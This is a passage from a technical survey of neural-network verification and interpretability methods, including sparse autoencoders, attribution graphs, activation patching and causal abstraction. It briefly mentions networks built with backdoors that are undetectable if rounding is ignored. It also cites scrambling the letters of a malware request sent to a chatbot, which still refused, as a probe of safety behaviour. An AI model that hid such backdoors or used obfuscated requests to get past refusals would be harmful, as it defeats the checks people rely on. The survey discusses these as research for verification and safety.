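The new version also lets a query refer to hidden layers, which Cordeiro and colleagues had complained was not possible before. Someone who had found the direction $w$ and threshold $c$ for "pedestrian ahead" could now write the rule about internal variables as a query. A query can also include several networks, or two copies of one network to compare its outputs on different inputs, for example to require that the output never falls when an input rises. Every main-track benchmark in 2026 came with a version in the new language, although some tools fell back on the old one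 when the new one used constructs they didn't support.

The word `real` in the query matters because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not specify that order, and a graphics chip may change it from one run to the next.

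Because of rounding, a correct proof about real numbers can be false for the network that people run. Cordeiro and colleagues describe Jia and Rinard's method of searching for such failures. They also describe Zombori and colleagues' networks, which have backdoors that are undetectable to anyone who ignores rounding. Roy and colleagues chose to allow real-number verifiers. Users who write `real` explicitly accept that rounding may make the answer wrong, and they can write `float32` if they want a guarantee about 32-bit arithmetic.

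Rounding also caused problems for the competition's scoring. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a statement while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet $P$ exactly, and the organisers ran each counterexample in a fixed version of the software. If the network's output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample could not count against another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but does not show what would happen on a different machine. It is safer to prove a slightly stronger statement than you need, provided you can estimate how large the rounding errors might be.

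### When the inputs have physical meaning

ACAS Xu, the aircraft benchmark, comes closest to the ideal case because its five inputs are physical quantities. Each network has one output for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the smallest output.

Take the rule about an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. If $y_1$ is the output for "clear of conflict", the verifier looks for an encounter of this kind where

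$$y_1 \leq y_2, \quad y_1 \leq y_3, \quad y_1 \leq y_4 \quad \text{and} \quad y_1 \leq y_5.$$

The network meets the requirement if no input violates it. The benchmark has ten such properties, four of which apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, making 186 problems. The original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

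Each of the 47 violations is a specific encounter, with a distance, angles and speeds, so an engineer can examine it and judge whether the network or the requirement is at fault. A new variant of the benchmark tests whether outputs move steadily in one direction as an input changes, and four tools found violations in all 50 cases. The networks may be defective, but it is also plausible that the requirement is wrong.

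Somebody still had to decide which angles count as "directly ahead", but an aviation expert can do that directly in terms of the inputs.

### When the inputs are pixels

Conditions on what a camera image shows can rarely be written as constraints on its pixels. Cheng and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), studied a network from Audi that takes a camera image and suggests where the car should go next. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. The condition on the output is simple, but they considered it practically impossible to express "the road bends strongly to the right" in terms of pixels.

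Their solution was to train a small classifier, in effect a probe, on human-labelled images to recognise right-hand bends from the activations near the end of the network. The verifier then analyses only the last few layers, looking for activations where the classifier detects a right-hand bend but the network's output is to go far left.

It is difficult to decide which activations the proof should cover. If the verifier allows every possible image, it finds counterexamples that look nothing like a road, and experts reject them. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the range of activations on the training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, and limited the proof to that range. Because the proof doesn't apply outside that range, the car needs a monitor that raises a warning whenever the activations leave it.

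Under these conditions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight ahead, which seems a more likely mistake. Their classifier for vehicles in neighbouring lanes did about as well as chance, probably because the later layers had discarded information not needed for steering.

The classifier can also miss a bend, and the proof does not cover images where this happens. Cheng and colleagues therefore claim only a statistical guarantee, which depends on how often the classifier misses a bend.

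### Robustness around examples

The most common workaround avoids defining the concept. It starts from a labelled image $\hat{x}$ and requires the network to give the same answer for every image close to it:

$$\forall x:\ \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert \leq \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \text{class}(f(x)) = \text{class}(f(\hat{x})).$$

In the vision-transformer benchmark, $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, so each colour value can move by at most one step on a 255-step scale. If $\hat{x}$ shows a pedestrian, a proof covers every copy of that photograph altered within this limit, but not a photograph of the same person taken a second later. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that the regions verifiers can prove are generally too small to include the unseen images in a test set.

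Accuracy and provable robustness both fall quickly as the region grows. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses classifiers that its proposer trained to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10 photographs with $\varepsilon = 2/255$, one of them classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66%. For a network of the same design with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, those figures fell to 57% and 35%.

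Some benchmarks replace pixel noise with physically meaningful changes. MetaRoom tests whether a classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves, which is much closer to what a robot's designer cares about. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Using another network as the definition

A network that generates images can give the inputs physical meaning again. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, a generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead, plus four numbers that control the rest of the scene, and produces the camera image. Another network estimates the distance from that image. $P$ can then be a range of distances, as in ACAS Xu, and $Q$ requires the estimate to be close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved eight of these statements, refuted 12 and left one unsettled. The proofs cover only scenes that the generator can produce,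 and a counterexample may be due to a poorly generated image rather than a fault in the network that estimates distance.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider use a recogniser instead, as in the stop-sign example. The verifier encodes the recogniser $g$ and the network $f$ in one formula and searches for an image that $g$ classifies as containing a stop sign but for which $f$ does not output "slow down". They recommend training $g$ on different data from $f$, preferably with a different design, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators could supply recognisers as official references.

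Their experiments used very small networks, with at most a few dozen units per hidden layer, and they shrank the traffic-sign images to 16 by 16 pixels. For traffic signs, they proved that whenever $g$ recognised a given sign, $f$ did too. For handwritten digits, the same kind of statement was false in every case the verifier settled.

A counterexample like that may show a mistake by $g$ rather than by $f$, because $P$ includes every possible arrangement of pixels and $g$ may report a digit in what looks to a person like noise. Xie and colleagues try to exclude such images with another network, an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce normal images and does badly on strange ones. Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. If $g$ misses a stop sign covered in snow, the statement places no requirement on $f$ for that image, so it can be proved even if the car does not stop.

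### Activation patterns

Geng and colleagues propose using the network's units to define the condition. They record which units are on and which are off for examples of a class, and use simple statistics to find a pattern that the examples share. The statement is that every input with this pattern belongs to the class. In the two-unit network, the pattern "both units on" covers every $x$ above 1, and $f(x)$ is exactly 1 for all of them. A pattern found from a few samples can therefore cover a far larger region than a small neighbourhood around each sample. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) applies patterns to the "weak left" advice in ACAS Xu and illustrates that they can cover areas well beyond the small box around a reference input.

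However, the pattern may not match what a person means by the class. Some images that fit the pattern for "pedestrian" might contain no pedestrian. Like the braking rule about internal variables, the pattern can also miss a pedestrian whom the network overlooks, and people have to find it again after retraining. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) reports that people still design most specifications by hand, despite such attempts at automation. Hand design works for aircraft distances and speeds, but for "pedestrian" the engineer still has to find a part of the network that reliably represents one.

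## Breaking a network into parts that can be named

A verifier can check a rule such as "whenever the network represents a pedestrian ahead, it brakes" only if someone supplies the direction $w$ and the threshold $c$ that stand for "pedestrian ahead". A single neuron rarely represents such a concept, because superposition spreads each feature across several neurons. The main alternatives are to split up a network's activations, trace how the pieces interact, split up its weights, or train a new network whose parts are easier to read.

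### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a mixture of a few items from a long list. Each item is a candidate feature. If $h$ is the layer's activations, the equations that Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give amount to

$$a = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}} \approx h.$$

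Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives one feature a score, and $\phi$ sets the low scores to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction one feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for an 8-billion-parameter language model. In these SAEs, $h$ has 4,096 numbers and $a$ has about 65,000, of which only 50 or 100 are nonzero at a time.

A typical training loss is

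$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i.$$

The sum is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, which discourages using many features at once. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) follows this standard practice with $\lambda = 5$. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The penalty also rises with the strength of each feature, so it tends to make active features too weak.

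SAEs differ in their choice of $\phi$. A ReLU keeps every positive score, a JumpReLU keeps scores above a threshold, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. With a ReLU, feature $i$ is active exactly when $w_i \cdot h + b_i > 0$, so the encoder supplies both $w = w_i$ and $c = -b_i$ for a formal rule. With TopK, a feature's activity also depends on the scores of all the others, which makes the rule much longer.

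The two-neuron layer that represented pedestrians, cyclists and traffic cones shows what an SAE can miss. Suppose a ReLU SAE has learned those three directions and uses them for both encoding and decoding. When only a pedestrian is present, it reconstructs $(1, 0)$ perfectly. When a cyclist is also present, $h$ is $(0.5, 0.87)$, both features get an activation of 0.5, and the reconstruction is $(0.25, 0.43)$, which points in the right direction but is half as long as $h$. When all three are present, $h$ is $(0, 0)$. The SAE reconstructs this perfectly with no active features, so a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the right features are active.

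A *transcoder* has the same form but predicts what part of the network computes:

$$W_{\text{dec}}\, \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \text{MLP}(h).$$

In a transformer, the MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) process each word or word fragment separately, while attention layers move information from one word or fragment to another. It is easier to work out how one feature affects another with a transcoder, which describes what an MLP does with its input, than with an SAE, which describes what a layer contains.

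Neither comes with names for its features. Usually, software collects the inputs that activate a feature and a language model summarises what they have in common. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found human labels more reliable than the model's. But the researchers also made mistakes, such as taking one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9".

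Features can also be narrower than the concept someone has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Adding more features to the transcoder made each one more specific. Sometimes a broad feature is also inactive on cases that a narrower feature covers, so it represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". A feature that looks like "pedestrian" could similarly be inactive for people on crossings, and a braking rule based on it would not cover them.

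### Do sparse autoencoders beat a simple probe?

The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and its reconstruction error was still 21.7%. For a small 18-layer language model, they reduced the error to 11.5% with 10 million features. Even modest errors can damage a model's output badly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an SAE with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had 10% of the way through its training.

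The missing part may include information that someone needs. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes were better than SAEs at detecting kinds of harmful requests that were not in the training data. The team then scaled back its research on SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues also note that researchers have found SAEs to perform poorly at classification and at steering a model by changing its activations.

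Probes unsurprisingly do well on such tasks, because a probe can use all of $h$ and learns from examples labelled with the exact property of interest. An SAE has to reconstruct everything in the layer with a few features at a time, and it is trained without labels for the properties that matter.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) summarise their reply in their paper's title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. This division of work seems right. Engineers already have plenty of labelled images of pedestrians, so for the braking rule they should start with a probe. An SAE could be more useful for finding what else the network responds to, such as road markings that often appear near pedestrians.

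*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, much of the effort of training a transcoder might be unnecessary. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders reconstructed the model better than its strongly active neurons did and had features that were easier to interpret.

### Tracing one answer through the network

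An *attribution graph* shows how features combined to produce one particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs from a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

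Here $x^{\ell}$ denotes the input activations of layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ denotes the reconstruction of its MLP's output. The sparsity penalty uses $\tanh$, which levels off at 1. A very strong feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately strong one, which makes the penalty closer to a count of the active features.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the transcoder. The resulting model chose the same next word as the original on about half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. That is too unreliable for explaining a particular answer, so they made two adjustments for each prompt. They added back whatever the reconstruction missed, as *error nodes* that nobody can interpret. They also held the attention patterns at their values from the original model. These patterns control how much each position in the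 text draws on earlier ones. With both adjustments, the output matches the original model's exactly on that prompt.

With attention fixed, the effects on each feature simply add up. The connection from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect on $t$ of each unit of it. If three connections into a feature have strengths of 3, 2 and −1, its score before the threshold is 4. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software keeps only the most influential parts of the graph. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. People then label the features that remain and group similar ones together.

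In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips Texas. When they tested the longer route by suppressing the Texas features in the real model and activating California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

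They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they stress that even the successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Many of the failures involve attention. When Haiku was asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it chose option B through its attention patterns, so the graph contained features for answering "B" but no explanation of why B was the right option.

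Other failures come from poor reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters in a request for malware and gave it to Haiku, which refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. This is a serious limitation for safety work, since people often want safety rules to cover this sort of unusual input.

A graph also explains only one prompt, while a specification usually covers every input that meets some condition. The transcoder has connection strengths that stay the same across prompts, but many of the strongest connections are between features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results for two-digit addition, which, unlike most subjects, has few enough cases that they could look at all 10,000. For 36 + 59, some features estimate the rough size of the answer, while others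 compute its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The same kinds of connection appear across the other sums.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making these graphs from models whose weights are public. Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take nearly 4,000 hours on an H100, a chip that AI companies use for training.

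### Splitting the weights

*Parameter decomposition* splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. The pieces belong to the original network, so there is less risk of explaining a replacement that works differently. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, published a new version called VPD in 2026. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

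Each term, or *subcomponent*, measures how far the activations point along the direction $V_c$ and adds that much of the direction $U_c$ to the output. There are many ways to split a matrix like this, and VPD searches for one in which only a few subcomponents are needed for each input.

To find it, a helper network predicts how important each subcomponent is at each position in the text, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by some number between $g$ and 1. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ always stays fully on, while one with $g = 0$ can be on, off or anywhere in between. The model's output should stay about the same whatever combination of multipliers is used. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses some random ones and also searches for ones that change the output as much as possible.

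This strict test rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. Someone could invent a separate component for every training example, each of which reproduces the right output for that example. If only one component were ever on at a time, the reconstruction would be perfect, but it wouldn't explain how the network works. Under VPD's test, components for other examples may also be on, and they would spoil the output.

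Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a small four-layer language model. The decomposition uses about 10,000 of the nearly 39,000 subcomponents they allowed, with an average of 205 at each position. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what it had been 8–12% of the way through training. Language models improve fastest at the start of training, so the decline is smaller than the percentage suggests. The percentage is similar to the one for GPT-4's SAE, even though VPD replaced the matrices in all four layers, but the two models are too different for a fair comparison.

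VPD has two advantages over transcoders. First, it doesn't keep dividing features into narrower ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all their extra features. Second, VPD also works on attention layers, which attribution graphs don't explain. For example, one subcomponent responds to the word "it" and another to forms of "to be", and together they help the model detect phrases such as "it is".

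The method does not yet give a full description of a network. A long enough search finds combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that wreck the output when switched off. Bushnaq and colleagues also concede that their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not what function connects them. They changed how the model completes emoticons by editing one subcomponent by hand, though they had picked an easy case. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

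### Training a network to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train networks that were more readable from the start. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

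They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

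1. An early layer computes two signals. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
3. The model outputs the matching mark.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. In another task, the model has to close a nested list with two brackets and a flat list with one. The circuit estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and the full model did start closing long nested lists with a single bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence of understanding than a plausible set of labels, because they used the circuit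 to find a failure they had not already seen.

More zero weights make a model of a given size worse at predicting code. A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model that performs equally well. Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Their circuits also describe the model only on the chosen tasks. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of them, and the others could matter on different inputs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging about the rest of the network, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

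A weight-sparse model might also help explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained one alongside an existing model, together with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

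### Choosing a method

The methods that work on the largest models generally give the least complete descriptions. They also need different amounts of human work:

| Method | Example | Model size | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | *Qwen-Scope* | Up to 35 billion weights | Checking labels that software writes |
| Attribution graph | Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size not public) | A few hours for a short prompt, according to Anthropic |
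| Parameter decomposition | Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million weights | Tracing circuits by hand, with automatic labels |
| Weight-sparse training | Gao and colleagues | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | About a day per circuit |

For a large existing model, the choice of method depends mostly on whether you already know which concept the statement should mention. If you do, and have labelled examples, a probe takes less compute than an SAE and is likely to be more accurate. If you don't, you can use an SAE to find candidates, but Ladner and Althoff found that its active features can change considerably when someone rewords the input. An attribution graph is worth the extra hours when you need to know whether the model uses a feature to reach a particular answer, which a probe cannot show.

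Parameter decomposition suits a small model when the statement has to cover attention or refer to the weights themselves. Weight-sparse training is an option only for someone who can choose the network. That could include a manufacturer designing a pedestrian detector, which can be far smaller than a chatbot, so the extra computation may be manageable. However, Gao and colleagues tested the method on Python code, and pedestrians are much harder to define than the quotation marks in that code.

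## Checking that a description matches the network

Researchers who find a direction that seems to represent "pedestrian ahead", or a circuit that seems to control when a car brakes, still have to check that interpretation against the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards. A description has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. A long enough lookup table could reproduce the network's outputs without matching its activations.

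The weakest test compares outputs on sample inputs. For a circuit $S$ and a network $f$, the *circuit error* is the share of $n$ samples on which they disagree:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[S(x_i) \neq f(x_i)].$$

A stronger test is to change activations inside the network and check whether the description predicts the effect. Other tests prove that the description and the network agree for every input in a continuous region, so the result does not depend on samples. But a proof about outputs does not check the intermediate steps.

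### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the technique as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs:

1. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".
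3. The researcher repeats the second run but replaces the activations at one layer and one position with the saved ones.

If the output of the third run moves towards "Paris", those activations were enough to change the answer in that context. Researchers usually repeat the experiment across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

They also tend to patch one component at a time, which can miss interactions between components. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out which ones. Suppose component A feeds component B, B normally copies A's output, and both output 0 on the original input. If $a$ and $b$ are their outputs, two hypotheses about the final result might be

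$$y = a + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = a + b + a(b - a).$$

If you patch A to 1, B also becomes 1, and both formulas give 2. If you patch only B to 1, $a$ stays at 0 and both give 1. No patch to a single component can separate the two hypotheses. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ together separates them, because the first formula then gives 1 and the second gives 0.

In real models the connections are messier, and single patches do detect such interactions slightly. Kadu and colleagues made 185 comparisons in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and two newer Qwen models. In 171 of them, the mean-square signal from the interaction was more than ten times as large when they patched both components as when they patched one.

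A hidden interaction may still be too small to matter. One well-known GPT-2 circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". When Kadu and colleagues changed one attention head (a part of an attention layer) in this circuit, the effect of a later head typically changed by only 2.62%. They call this result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. Single patches seem to have been roughly accurate for that connection.

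### Causal abstraction

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. *Causal abstraction* compares the network with a proposed algorithm. An *alignment map* matches each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory.

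Suppose the proposed algorithm for braking has two variables. $p$ is true if there is a pedestrian ahead, $t$ is true if a collision is less than four seconds away, and the car brakes if both are true. Take one input with a steel plate on the road three seconds ahead, and another with a pedestrian far in the distance. The algorithm does not brake for either input, but it does if you copy $p$ from the second into the first. If the alignment is right, copying the matching activations should make the network brake too.

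This swap is an *interchange intervention*. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) as the proportion of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i;\ h_p \leftarrow h_p(x_i')) = A(x_i;\ p \leftarrow p(x_i'))\big].$$

Here $A$ is the algorithm, $h_p$ is the part of the activations that the map assigns to $p$, and $x_i'$ is the input that supplies the new value. Researchers can rarely try every swap, so they estimate IIA from samples and usually accept an approximate match.

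### When several explanations pass

An explanation is *identifiable* if only one candidate can pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows that this condition can fail even for tiny networks.

Checking is hard partly because a single neuron can fit several descriptions. If a neuron computes $x_1 + x_2$ for two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its value can be 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The way later neurons use this value rules out some descriptions, but often not all.

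Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and then listed every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

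As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer readings, so a large model that uses its neurons for many tasks might be less ambiguous. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These counts came from exhaustive searches, which nobody can run on a language model.

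Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that a model can have several explanations, since all of them could be good enough to predict or control it. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict behaviour on familiar inputs, but it is less reassuring for a rule about internal variables. Two mappings for "pedestrian" could agree on every test image and disagree in fog, and what the rule requires would then depend on which mapping the engineer had chosen.

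### Alignment maps that are too flexible

Most researchers restrict the alignment map to linear functions, such as rotations of the activations, though causal abstraction does not require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves the task unless the map is restricted in some such way.

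The most important assumption is that different inputs never produce identical activations at any layer, so the activations always contain enough information to identify the input. A flexible enough map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce new activations that lead the network to the right output. The map then performs the computation that researchers meant to find in the network.

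Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on the task with John and Mary. The maps reached 100% IIA on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The IIA of linear maps tracked the model's actual ability more closely during training. The flexible maps also did badly on test sentences with names that did not appear in the sentences used to find the maps.

These results suggest two easy checks. Researchers can repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights, and if the score stays high, the original score is weak evidence for the description. They can also test the map on data unlike the data they used to find it, such as streets in another city. Restricting the map to linear functions also helps, but it assumes that the network stores the concept linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways.

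*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) addresses the easier question of whether two models use the same algorithm, whatever that algorithm is. Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task, and check whether the two groups of variants can be told apart by their activations. On the John and Mary task, models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.13 on average when compared with each other, against 0.73 and 0.92 for comparisons within a family. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families. Researchers could use the method to apply findings about a small model to a larger one, but any mistakes about the small model would carry over too.

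### Features that depend on the random seed

SAEs have a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, the SAEs had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. SAEs with TopK were less consistent than those with ReLU and an L1 penalty.

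Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction within about 46 degrees of it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This figure can't be compared directly with the 30%, because the models, the number of features and the matching rules differed.

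Most features in the experiment reappeared either nearly every time (stable) or almost never (unstable). Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial things like punctuation or fragments of words.

Taken together, though, the unstable features covered much the same subspace in each SAE, so they were not just noise. Similarly, one person might describe positions on a map by how far north and east they are, and another by how far north-east and north-west. Both can describe every position, but only the first uses "north" as a direction. Someone who wants to use an SAE feature in a braking rule should therefore train several SAEs and prefer a feature that recurs across them. If "pedestrian" is one of the unstable features, a rule about the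 whole subspace may be safer than a rule about one direction.

### Circuits with proven guarantees

Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, but checking a circuit means comparing two. Hadad and colleagues get around this by placing the circuit next to the full network, feeding both the same input and treating the pair as a single larger network. A verifier can then prove that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$:

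$$\forall z \in \mathcal{Z}:\ \lVert S(z) - f(z) \rVert \leq \delta.$$

The region $\mathcal{Z}$ contains small neighbourhoods around a set of images. Running the circuit alone also requires choosing values for the components outside it. In this version, these values stay fixed, for example at zero.

A second version tests that choice by giving the circuit a sample image while the components outside it take any values they could have in the full network for some input in $\mathcal{Z}$. The proof then covers a continuous range of patches instead of only zeros or averages.

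For comparison, Hadad and colleagues also searched for circuits in the ordinary way, by checking samples, and then tested whether those circuits matched the network across the whole region:

| Images | Sampled circuits that held up | Average size, sampled | Average size, proven | Average time for a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
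| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet runway images | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sizes are numbers of neurons for the digits and numbers of filters (small pattern detectors) for the other images. Sampling took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere very close to the images used to find them. The proven circuits hold everywhere in the region and are only slightly larger. When the test varied the patches instead of the images, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed.

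People generally prefer small circuits, but "smallest" can mean several things. The cancelling copies of $x_1$ from the earlier XOR example belong to a larger network with six parts:

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The network XORs all six together, which gives $x_2$. Four notions of minimality pick out different circuits:

| Notion | Requirement | Example |
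|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

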